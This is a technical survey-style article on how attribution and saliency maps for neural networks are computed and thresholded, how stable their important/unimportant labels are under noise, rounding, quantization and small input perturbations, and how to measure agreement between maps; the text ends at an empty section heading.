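# Stability and Thresholding of Saliency and Attribution Maps for Neural Networks

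## Attribution maps, threshold rules and measures of agreement

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a set of scores for how much each part of a neural network's input mattered to one of the network's outputs. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or small regions, and the output is the number the network computes for one class, such as "goldfish". Software usually draws these scores over the picture as a heat map. In attribution maps for text, each word or word fragment (a token) gets a score.

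The scores are continuous, but many uses of a map, such as drawing a box around an object or reporting that a diagnosis rested on one part of a scan, require deciding which regions count. A threshold rule turns each score into a label, usually "important" or "not important". The reliability of the labels depends on both the scores and the rule, and two maps that look alike as heat maps can produce different labels.

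### How a map is made

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the network as a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns one number. An attribution method takes f and x and returns d scores. Their central claim is that every method depends on assumptions, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent, and that the families of methods differ mainly in those assumptions.

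The simplest maps use the derivative of the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the class score near a given image by a linear function and took the size of each pixel's slope as its importance:

score of a pixel = |∂(class score) / ∂(pixel value)|

A colour pixel has three values, so its score in the map is the largest absolute slope of the class score with respect to any of the three. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. A high pixel score means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the class score a lot, but taking the absolute value discards whether the class score would rise or fall.

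A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. But f is already flat from x = 1 onward, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ (often a black image) to the real input x:

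IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in f. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over steps replaces the integral, and Sundararajan et al. found that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

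The scores can depend heavily on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute scores of (½, ½) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). Any cut-off between 0 and ½ would classify x₁ as important with the first baseline and unimportant with the second, even though the model and input are the same. The formula also always gives a black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, however the network uses that pixel.

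Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid than the pixels. A convolutional network applies many filters to an image, and each filter yields a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. The procedure of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, starts from the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of each Aₖ and averages these derivatives over the cells, which gives one weight αₖ per feature map. Then it combines the maps:

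L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For the VGG network, the map has 14 × 14 cells, which software interpolates to the size of the image. The ReLU removes negative values, which Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned probably mark regions belonging to other classes. When they left it out, the maps located objects less well.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output value f(x), which it treats as a quantity of "relevance", and distributes it backward one layer at a time. If neuron j holds relevance Rⱼ, each neuron i that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ, the activation of i multiplied by the connecting weight:

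Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) × Rⱼ

Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Sarpong and Commey note that this basic rule is numerically unstable when the denominator is near zero. If two inputs contribute 3.0 and −2.9 to a neuron with relevance 1, the denominator is 0.1 and the inputs receive 30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 15 and −14.5, but they sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

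Ideally, two networks that compute the same function with different internal weights would get the same attribution map, a property that bears on stability. Sarpong and Commey credit LRP with this property for its standard rules on specific architectures. Sundararajan and colleagues disagree, and they present two small networks that produce the same output for every input but get different LRP scores at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. Given this counterexample, it is safer not to assume that LRP has the property without checking the specific architecture and rule. Gradients and Integrated Gradients have it because they depend only on the function.

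The remaining methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. A patch's occlusion score is the class output for the full image minus the class output with the patch covered, so a positive score means that covering the patch lowered the class output.

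RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covers many places at once, at random. The steps are these:

1. Draw a small grid of ones and zeros, each cell being 1 with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the image size and crop it at a random offset, which gives a mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network, and record the class score.
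4. Repeat for N masks. The score of a pixel is the average of (class score × mask value at that pixel), divided by the average mask value.

RISE uses a small grid because masking each pixel independently would make the number of possible masks enormous, and because scattered single-pixel changes can sharply change a network's output on their own. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smoothing, a RISE score is the mean prediction over the masks that keep the pixel. A pixel with no influence therefore scores about as high as the average masked prediction rather than zero, so a cut-off that suits Integrated Gradients would make no sense for RISE.

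| Method | Network runs per map | Can scores be negative? | Does the method draw random samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One | No, after the absolute value | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Tens to hundreds | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | One | No | No |
| LRP | One | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | One per patch position, plus the full image | Yes | No |
| RISE | One per mask | No, when the output is a probability | Yes |

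### From scores to labels

Raw scores from different methods, or from one method on different images, rarely share a scale, so most software normalizes a map before displaying it. One common way is to divide every score by the largest, so that the top value is 1. Another is to subtract the smallest score first, so that the scores span the full range from 0 to 1. Either way, each region's normalized score depends on the map's extreme values as well as on the region itself.

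Only a few threshold rules are in general use. A fixed cut-off labels a region important if its score exceeds a set number. A fraction-of-maximum rule sets the cut-off at a fixed fraction of the map's largest score; Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% when they turned Grad-CAM maps into bounding boxes. A top-K% rule uses only the order of the scores. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) formally define it as ranking the pixels from highest to lowest score, then labelling the top K% as 1 ("important") and the rest as 0 ("not important").

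Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, computes the cut-off from the map's own scores. Each possible cut-off splits the scores into an upper and a lower group. If these groups hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the regions and have mean scores m₁ and m₂, the method picks the cut-off with the largest value of w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)². It works well when the scores form two clumps, but it also returns a cut-off when they do not.

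The following made-up row of eight regions shows how far apart the rules can land.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Fixed cut-off, 0.4 | | | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| 15% of maximum (0.12) | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Top 25% (two regions) | | | yes | yes | | | | |
| Otsu's method | | | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |

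Depending on the rule, two to five regions are labeled important, and only c and d get the label under every rule. Normalization alone can also change the result. After division by 0.80, region f has a score of 0.45 and passes the fixed cut-off of 0.4 that it failed before. The other three rules give the same labels before and after this division because it preserves the order and ratios of the scores. The top-K% rule has a different weakness, as it always labels the same number of regions important, even on a map of pure noise.

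Some threshold rules use two cuts. To separate object from background, Simonyan and colleagues built a colour model of the object from pixels above the 95% quantile of the map and one of the background from pixels below the 30% quantile, leaving out the pixels in between. Three labels suit maps with signed scores. A region supports the output if its score is above +t, opposes it if the score is below −t, and is neutral otherwise. With t = 0.2, scores of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3 become "supports", "neutral" and "opposes". Sundararajan and colleagues similarly coloured the words of a question red for positive scores, blue for negative scores and grey for zero.

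The sign of an attribution score can matter a lot in some cases. In a retinal photograph from a patient with diabetic eye disease, the same group found that the edges of lesions had positive scores for the predicted severity grade, while their interiors had negative ones. They interpreted this as evidence that the network focused on the boundary. Taking absolute values would have merged edge and interior into one region marked as important. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so it cannot show which regions oppose the prediction.

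### Measuring agreement between two maps

To say that labels are stable, one needs a number for how well two maps agree. Top-K overlap takes the K highest-scoring elements of each map and reports the share that both sets have in common. (K is a count here, whereas the top-K% rule uses a percentage.) Anani and colleagues describe an earlier use of it by Levine and colleagues, who compared the top scores for an image with those for a perturbed copy. Intersection over union (IoU) compares two binary masks of any size: the area they share, divided by the area that either covers. Rank correlation uses the full order of the scores. In Spearman's version, with n elements, no ties, and dᵢ for the difference between element i's ranks in the two maps,

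ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

These measures can differ widely on the same pair of maps. For example, a second map might differ from the row above in only two regions, with c falling from 0.45 to 0.38 and f rising from 0.36 to 0.45. The rank correlation is high, at 0.90, but the top-2 overlap is 50% because f replaces c as the second-highest region. The fixed cut-off of 0.4 produces masks with an IoU of 0.5, whereas under either the 15% rule or Otsu's the two masks are identical and the IoU is 1. A report that two maps agree is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure and, for IoU, the threshold rule.

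Top-K overlap also has a chance level. If the second map is unrelated to the first, each of the n elements is equally likely to be among its K highest. Each element in the first map's top K then has a probability of K/n of being in the second map's top K too. The expected number of shared elements is therefore K × K/n, and dividing by K gives an expected overlap of K/n. If K is a quarter of the elements, two unrelated maps overlap by 25% on average.

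On a Grad-CAM grid of 14 × 14 = 196 cells, two random masks of K = 49 cells each share about 12 cells on average. This is an overlap of 25%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points across pairs. Rescaling the overlap to (overlap − K/n) / (1 − K/n), where n is the number of cells in the grid, corrects for chance, so an overlap of 70% becomes 0.6. IoU has a lower chance level, because for two masks of equal size an overlap of 25% corresponds to an IoU of 1/7, or about 14%.

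K/n is a low baseline for real images. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so even the maps of two unrelated photographs may share more than K/n of their top elements. The overlap with maps from other images, or from an untrained network, is a fairer baseline than the overlap expected by chance.

### What varies, and which consistency it tests

Two maps can differ because the input changed, because the trained model changed, or because the method drew different random samples. Stability under one of these changes implies nothing about stability under the others.

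Input stability is agreement between the maps of an input and of a slightly changed copy. Anani and colleagues define a failure of stability as a case where the network makes the same prediction for x and x′ but the maps differ. The prediction must be the same because a map that did not change when the prediction did would be suspect. Sarpong and Commey list a formal version for the scores, "Lipschitz stability", which requires the distance between two maps to be at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They report that plain gradient maps do not satisfy it in practice.

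Retraining consistency is agreement between the maps of models trained in the same way from different random seeds or data samples. It is less obvious here how much agreement to require. If two training runs produce the same function with different weights, any difference between their maps is an artefact of the attribution method, which was the complaint against LRP above. More often, the runs produce somewhat different functions, and the maps may differ because the models use different evidence. That difference is still a problem for a user who wants to learn about the task rather than about one particular model.

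Repeat-run consistency is the agreement between maps computed repeatedly for the same input and the same trained model. RISE maps vary between runs because each is estimated from a finite number of random masks. The typical error shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving the error takes four times as many masks. SmoothGrad also samples randomly, since it averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input. Input gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LRP and occlusion do not, so for an ordinary network they return the same map each time, up to rounding. Their perfect repeat-run consistency therefore does not count in their favor. Fixing the random seed of RISE makes its repeated maps identical but leaves the same sampling error in each one.

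A comparison between two methods falls under none of these headings. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. This low correlation does not show that any of the six methods was unstable, because different scores can be correct answers to different questions, as in the example with f = x₁x₂.

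### Stable is not the same as faithful

Faithfulness is how far a map reflects what the model used. A procedure that marked the centre of every image as important would score perfectly on all three kinds of consistency, but its maps would contain no information about the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that suppresses negative signals on the way back through the network, can come close to this, even though it produces crisp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiment Sarpong and Commey summarize, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random values and got visually similar guided backpropagation maps. A map that barely changes when the trained weights are randomized cannot be good evidence of what the network learned.

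Faithfulness is harder to test directly than stability, because nobody has the true map to compare with. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed testing a map against the network rather than against the object that a person would point to. A network may classify a picture as "car" partly because of the road, and comparison with the object would penalise a map that correctly marks the road. The deletion test removes pixels in order of decreasing score and tracks the probability of the class; a steep early fall is evidence that the map is faithful. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and looks for a steep rise.

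Removing pixels may produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the class score may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this problem with an earlier test of this type. Petsiuk and colleagues saw a related problem in the insertion test, where the network might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon, and they started from a blurred image to reduce this risk. A deletion score is therefore evidence about faithfulness, but it also depends on how the network responds to unfamiliar images.

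Stability and faithfulness can also conflict. Some networks have gradients that differ sharply between two nearly identical images. A faithful map of those gradients must also differ sharply, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong for at least one of the images.

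## When a small change in a score flips a label

A region's label flips only if its score crosses the threshold, so a score far from the threshold can move a lot without consequence. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, state the condition for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to flag a patient for extra care. If an error changes a score, the decision can flip only when

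|score − threshold| ≤ |error|

The number of flips therefore depends on the size and direction of the errors and the share of scores near the threshold. Zhang and Chu's models give one score per person, whereas an attribution map gives one per pixel or region, but for any score with a threshold, the label flips when an error moves the score across it.

### The probability of a flip

A probability requires an assumption about the errors. Suppose that a region's noise-free score has margin m from the threshold, and that each pass adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The noisy score lands on the wrong side of the threshold with probability

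p = Φ(−|m|/s)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. This formula and the ones below follow from elementary probability, not from a study of attribution maps. Two independent passes disagree if exactly one of them lands on the wrong side, which has probability 2p(1 − p).

| Margin divided by noise, \|m\|/s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip probability p | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
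| Two passes disagree | 50% | 43% | 27% | 4.4% | 0.27% |

Only the ratio of margin to noise matters. Averaging several passes helps because it shrinks s.

In practice, a user doesn't know the noise-free score and sees only the margin d from one pass. The difference between the scores from two passes has standard deviation √2 × s. If the user knows nothing else about the score, a second pass will give the other label with probability Φ(−|d|/(√2 s)). For a region whose measured score is one s above the threshold, this probability is 24%.

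For a whole map, let ρ be the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of pixels per unit of score. Adding up the flip probabilities over all margins gives

flipped fraction ≈ 2ρ ∫₀^∞ Φ(−m/s) dm = √(2/π) × s × ρ ≈ 0.8 × s × ρ

This compares a noisy map with the noise-free one. For two noisy maps, the factor is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Both formulas assume that the density is roughly constant within a few s of the threshold.

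For example, suppose most pixels score near zero and the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. At a cut-off of 0.1 the density is about 3.7, so noise of s = 0.02 flips about 5.9% of the pixels. At a cut-off of 0.4 the same noise flips only 0.3%, but that cut-off labels only 1.8% of the pixels important, compared with 37% at the lower one. In both cases the flips amount to about 16% of the important area and the masks from two noisy passes have an IoU of about 0.80, so the share of all pixels that keep their label is a misleading measure of stability when few pixels are important.

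### Six regions of one image

In this invented example of occlusion, a classifier gives an image a score of 0.90 for some class, and covering each of six regions in turn gives the outputs below. A region's attribution score is 0.90 minus the output when that region is covered, and the cut-off is 0.10.

| Region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with region covered | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
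| Attribution score | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Important at cut-off 0.10? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Score if the full image gives 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Flip probability, noise of 0.02 per output | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

The last row assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of the seven outputs. A score is the difference between two outputs, so its noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.028. Region 3 has a margin of 0.01, so its label flips with probability Φ(−0.35) ≈ 0.36. Two runs would give it different labels 46% of the time.

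Under the top-3 rule, regions 3 and 4 are the close candidates for third place. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the full-image output and leaves a gap of 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02, with noise of standard deviation 0.028, so the two regions swap ranks with probability Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24. The top-3 rule returns the original labels in about 76% of runs and the fixed cut-off in only about 34%, even though four of the six regions almost never flip under either rule.

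### How each threshold rule fails

The main weakness of a fixed cut-off is that a shift shared by all the scores can change a label. If the full-image output falls from 0.90 to 0.88, every score in the example drops by 0.02 and region 3 loses its label, even though covering it still gives 0.79. Repeating the six covered passes would not reveal the error, because it is in the full-image output, which is used to calculate every score.

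Zhang and Chu found a large shift of this kind when they ran a language model with 24 billion parameters using 8-bit numbers. On a task of predicting who has a job, the 8-bit version selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the 32-bit reference. It also passed a fairness test comparing selection rates between men and women, which the reference had failed. When Zhang and Chu made the 8-bit version select the same number of people as the reference, it failed too. Selecting a fixed number of people is a top-K rule, so removing the shared shift restored the original verdict. The 8-bit version also differed in its weights and software, so the change can't be attributed to arithmetic alone.

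A fraction-of-maximum rule partly offsets a shared shift in the scores, because the cut-off moves with the maximum. In the example, a cut-off of one third of the maximum starts at 0.107, just below region 3's score of 0.11. After the full-image output falls, the cut-off drops to 0.100 but region 3's score drops to 0.09, so the region's label still flips.

A greater danger of this rule is that every label depends on the largest score. If covering region 1 gives 0.56 instead of 0.58, region 1's score rises to 0.34 and the cut-off to 0.113. Region 3 then loses its label because region 1's score changed, even though region 1's own label was never in doubt. On a pixel map, this happens to many pixels at once. With the exponential scores from before, a 10% rise in the largest score raises the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.11, and almost a tenth of the important pixels lose their label.

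This matters because a few pixels often dominate a map. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) notes that people commonly clip the highest values before displaying a saliency map so that more than a few pixels are clearly visible. Replacing the maximum in the threshold rule with a high percentile, such as the 99th, would similarly prevent any single pixel from moving the cut-off far.

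Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change the top K, because the order stays the same. But when scores on either side of the boundary are nearly tied, a small change can swap them. Each region that enters the top K pushes another out, so if region 4 overtakes region 3, both labels change, even though the two scores may have moved by only 0.01 each. A fixed cut-off could have let region 4 in without removing region 3.

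Scores must change more to reduce the overlap further. In the example, the top-3 overlap falls to one region only if two of the three regions leave the top 3. This requires region 1 or region 2 to fall below region 5 or region 6, and the smallest score gap among those pairs is 0.18. Levine and colleagues use gaps between ranks in this way to bound how much a perturbation can reduce the overlap.

On a map with thousands of pixels, some scores on either side of the boundary are always nearly tied. If the noise is independent across pixels, a top-K% rule therefore flips about the same fraction of labels as a fixed cut-off at the same place. It does better only when the pixels share an error. Exact ties are worse, because the labels then depend on how the software sorts equal numbers. For example, if only 15% of the cells in a Grad-CAM map have positive scores and the rest are zero, a top-20%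 rule must label some of the zero-scoring cells important.

### Gradients that jump

The normal-noise model fits gradient maps badly, because their scores can jump. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into pieces, and within each piece its output is an exactly linear function of the input. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) describes this by treating each ReLU layer as a mask of ones and zeros on the layer's weight matrix, with a zero for every neuron that is off. The gradient is the product of the masked matrices:

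∇f(x) = wᵀ D_L W_L ⋯ D₂W₂ D₁W₁

Here W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices, D₁ to D_L are the masks, and w contains the output weights. The gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, which changes a mask and abruptly changes the gradient. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) assumes that two pieces whose masks differ in one neuron have different slopes, and notes that exceptions occur only for a negligible set of weights.

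A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + 3 × ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At x₁ = 0.500 and x₂ = 0.499, the second ReLU is off, the output is 0.500, and the gradient is (1, 0). Raising x₂ to 0.501 turns the second ReLU on. The output rises only to 0.503, but the gradient becomes (−2, 3). In absolute value, the score for x₁ goes from 1 to 2 and the score for x₂ goes from 0 to 3, so a top-1 rule switches its label from x₁ to x₂.

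A smaller change to the input is less likely to cross a boundary, but the jump is just as large if it does. The jump equals the slope of the output with respect to the switching neuron, multiplied by the slopes of that neuron with respect to the pixels, so one neuron can change many pixel scores at once. According to *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018), the dominant jumps occur when the switching neuron is in the layer with the fewest neurons.

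*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (2023) gives a method for finding where labels change along a straight line through input space, for maps whose scores are piecewise linear in the input. The method takes each linear piece in turn and solves for the interval on which a pixel's score stays at or above the threshold. In a plain gradient map, each score is constant within a piece, so a label under a fixed threshold can change only at a boundary between pieces, where the score can jump. Occlusion scores have no such jumps, because they are differences between outputs, and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

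Researchers have also suggested that gradient jumps make gradient maps look noisy. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) object that nobody had rigorously verified this, and propose instead that the maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones. To test whether maps can mark useless pixels, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) after replacing a 10 × 10 corner of every training image with random values. Accuracy hardly changed, but the maps gave nonzero scores to the corner, even though it carried no information about the class.

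That experiment is good evidence that some of the visible noise does not accurately reflect useful evidence. It doesn't test whether scores jump between neighbouring inputs, so both explanations could be true. Irrelevant scores could also make labels less stable without any jumps, by putting more scores near a low threshold.

### The output and the class being explained

A classifier usually computes a raw number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. An attribution method can explain either a logit or a probability. Sarpong and Commey use the logit as the output f for models with several classes, and they ask authors to report their assumptions with the map.

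The choice between probabilities and logits can flip labels even without noise. Suppose the outputs in the six-region example are probabilities from a two-class model. The difference between the two logits is then the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the full image. Recomputing the six scores as differences in log-odds gives 1.87, 1.35, 0.87, 0.75, 0.20 and −0.39. The order is unchanged, so the top 3 are the same. But a cut-off at one third of the maximum is now 0.62, so it includes region 4, which it excluded on the probability scale. A fixed cut-off of 0.10 would also include region 5.

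For gradients, the relation between the two is

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x)

where z_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability. The sum brings in the gradients of all the other classes, so even the order of the pixels can differ between a logit map and a probability map. In a two-class model, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. At p = 0.999 this factor is about 0.001. A network that is very sure of its answer can therefore have probability gradients far below any fixed cut-off, whatever evidence it used.

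Software often explains whichever class has the highest output, so a small change in the outputs can change which class it explains. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same abdominal CT image in two software setups. The model classified the image as an abdominal CT scan when it ran on a single device and as a chest X-ray when it was spread over two GPUs. This can happen only if the difference between the setups' outputs exceeds the gap between the two leading classes, which is again a margin condition.

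Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to each image that would make the two setups disagree. They succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with image-only models and for 32% to 98% with models that combine images and text. These rates are a poor guide to how often the setups disagree in ordinary use, because the changes were chosen to cause disagreement.

When the explained class changes, the whole map can move. In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) made Grad-CAM maps for a picture of a spaniel and a kitten. The map for "cocker spaniel" highlighted the dog's head, but the map for the runner-up, "toy poodle", was strongest near the paws. The two classes scored 57% and 8%, too far apart for rounding to swap them. If the scores were closer, rounding could change the top class and move the strongest part of the map from the head to the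 paws. Fixing the class before comparing maps avoids this, and the change of prediction can then be reported separately.

### Rounding errors

Two runs of the same network on the same image can give slightly different outputs even if the method draws no random numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP32), (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

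Accounts differ on how often the order of addition changes between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) studies operations in which many GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can vary from run to run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), citing work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, states that a language model's forward pass is identical from run to run and that the variation comes from the other requests a server processes in the same batch. He and colleagues requested 1,000 completions of one prompt with random sampling turned off and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical when the group used software whose results don't depend on the batch.

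These findings are compatible because they concern different operations, but the first may matter more for gradient maps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found variation in several operations, including the transposed convolution, which is mathematically the same as the backward pass through a convolutional layer. The two-dimensional version varied by up to 4.5 parts per million, averaged over the output values. This is a reason to check whether gradient maps are consistent across repeated runs, although software may use different code for the backward pass than for a transposed convolution.

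Changing the hardware also causes differences. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural network operations, does not guarantee bit-for-bit reproducibility across GPU designs. *DiFR* (2025) likewise says that batch-independent software helps only when the model, software and device all stay the same.

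At full precision, these errors are tiny compared with most margins. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a small graph network repeatedly and found that about 12% of the output values differed at all, and that the average relative variation was 2.6 parts per million. With the exponential scores used earlier, even noise of s = 0.000005 would flip only 0.8 × 0.000005 × 3.7 × 50,176 ≈ 0.7 pixels on a 224 × 224 map. The normal model is only a rough guide here, because the errors from one way of adding numbers on a GPU were clearly not normally distributed.

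In the most direct check on attribution maps, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran a trained image classifier, Inception V3, on several CPUs and GPUs. The class probabilities they list for a CPU and a GPU differ by less than 0.0001, and they report the same Grad-CAM maps on all the hardware. They compared heat maps rather than thresholded labels, so a few pixels near a cut-off could still have flipped. Zhang and Chu counted flips, but in decisions about people. With FP32, none of 204,204 decisions by a 4-billion-parameter language model on three GPUs differed from a 64-bit reference. A faster mode called TF32, which rounds numbers before multiplying them, flipped 41 decisions on one NVIDIA GPU and 39 on another. The two sets of people whose decisions flipped had an IoU of only 0.38, so who was affected depended partly on the GPU.

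Rounding can have a larger effect on gradient maps, because each ReLU is a threshold at zero. If a network has ten million ReLUs whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution (density 0.4 at zero), and the rounding noise is 0.000001, the formula for the flipped fraction predicts that 0.8 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 10,000,000 ≈ 3 of them switch in each pass. Most single neurons contribute little to the gradient, so the effect should usually be small, but its size no longer depends on the size of the rounding error.

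Lower precision makes the errors large enough to matter for ordinary margins. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measures how much the gap between a language model's two leading logits changes when the model runs on a different GPU. With FP32 computation, the median shift between two GPU types was 0.000018, about 3,000 times smaller than without it. This implies a shift of roughly 0.06 for BF16, a common 16-bit format. If the log-odds in the six-region example moved by 0.06, the full-image output of 0.90 would change by about 0.005 and the output with region 3 covered by about 0.010. If the full-image output fell and the covered output rose, region 3's score would drop by 0.015, more than its margin of 0.01. Image classifiers may have smaller shifts than language models, so this is only an indication of scale.

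FP16, another 16-bit format, is more precise than BF16 but has a much smaller range. *XU-RS* (2026) reports one attribution calculation for a Llama language model that gave non-finite values in FP16 and finite ones in BF16, probably because a number exceeded the FP16 range. Under a fraction-of-maximum rule, a single infinite score would put every finite score below the cut-off.

Quantization slightly changes the network itself, because it stores the weights with fewer bits. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared maps before and after 8-bit quantization for five image classifiers, labelling the top 20% of pixels in each map important. For Grad-CAM, the average IoU between the two sets of important pixels ranged from 0.47 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.88 for VGG19. Even for VGG19, whose maps had an average correlation of 0.98 with the originals, quantization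 replaced about 6% of the important pixels.

The results were worse for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image. Its average IoU was 0.80 for DenseNet161 but 0.14 for EfficientNet-B0, barely above the 0.11 expected from two unrelated masks of that size. Some of that disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling rather than quantization. Rabbi and colleagues found that accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would keep their maps, so checking that a compressed model still predicts well can't replace checking the labels in its maps.

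## Experiments that change the input slightly

In 2017, two groups reported cases in which two images look the same to a person and the network puts them in the same class, but their attribution maps differ. A user would expect the maps to agree. Researchers have since studied how much of the disagreement comes from the network, the attribution method, and the way they measure agreement.

### Searching for the most disruptive change

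Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, called a map fragile if someone can find a second image that looks the same and keeps the same predicted class, but has a substantially different map. They treated the search as an optimization problem:

maximize D(map of x, map of x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

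Here δ is the change to the image, ε limits its size, and D measures how much the map has changed. They tried three versions of D. The first increases as the scores of the K pixels that originally scored highest fall, the second as the map's centre of mass moves further, and the third as scores rise in a region chosen beforehand. They also divided each map by the sum of its scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor did not count as a change.

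The main experiment used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified all of them correctly. The attribution methods were the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes relevance backward as LRP does, but measures each neuron's activation relative to its activation on a reference input. As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by ε.

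Even the random control had a large effect. With ε = 8 on a 0–255 pixel scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Two unrelated maps of a 224 × 224 image, which has 50,176 pixels, would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The maps therefore still agreed far more than chance, but a top-1,000 rule would have labeled mostly different pixels as important.

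The optimized changes reduced both the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation much more than random changes did, without changing the predicted class or greatly affecting the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt. Maps for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, were more stable than maps for ImageNet.

Neither measure shows where the important pixels went. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes left the overall shape of a map mostly intact and disturbed it only locally, while optimized changes could move its focus to a different part of the image. In a photograph of a trailer truck, optimized changes moved the focus to a cloud above the truck with each of the three methods. A user who wants a box around the truck could tolerate the local disturbance, but not the move to the cloud. The example proves that such images exist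 near ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how often someone would encounter one by accident.

### Why the map can move while the output does not

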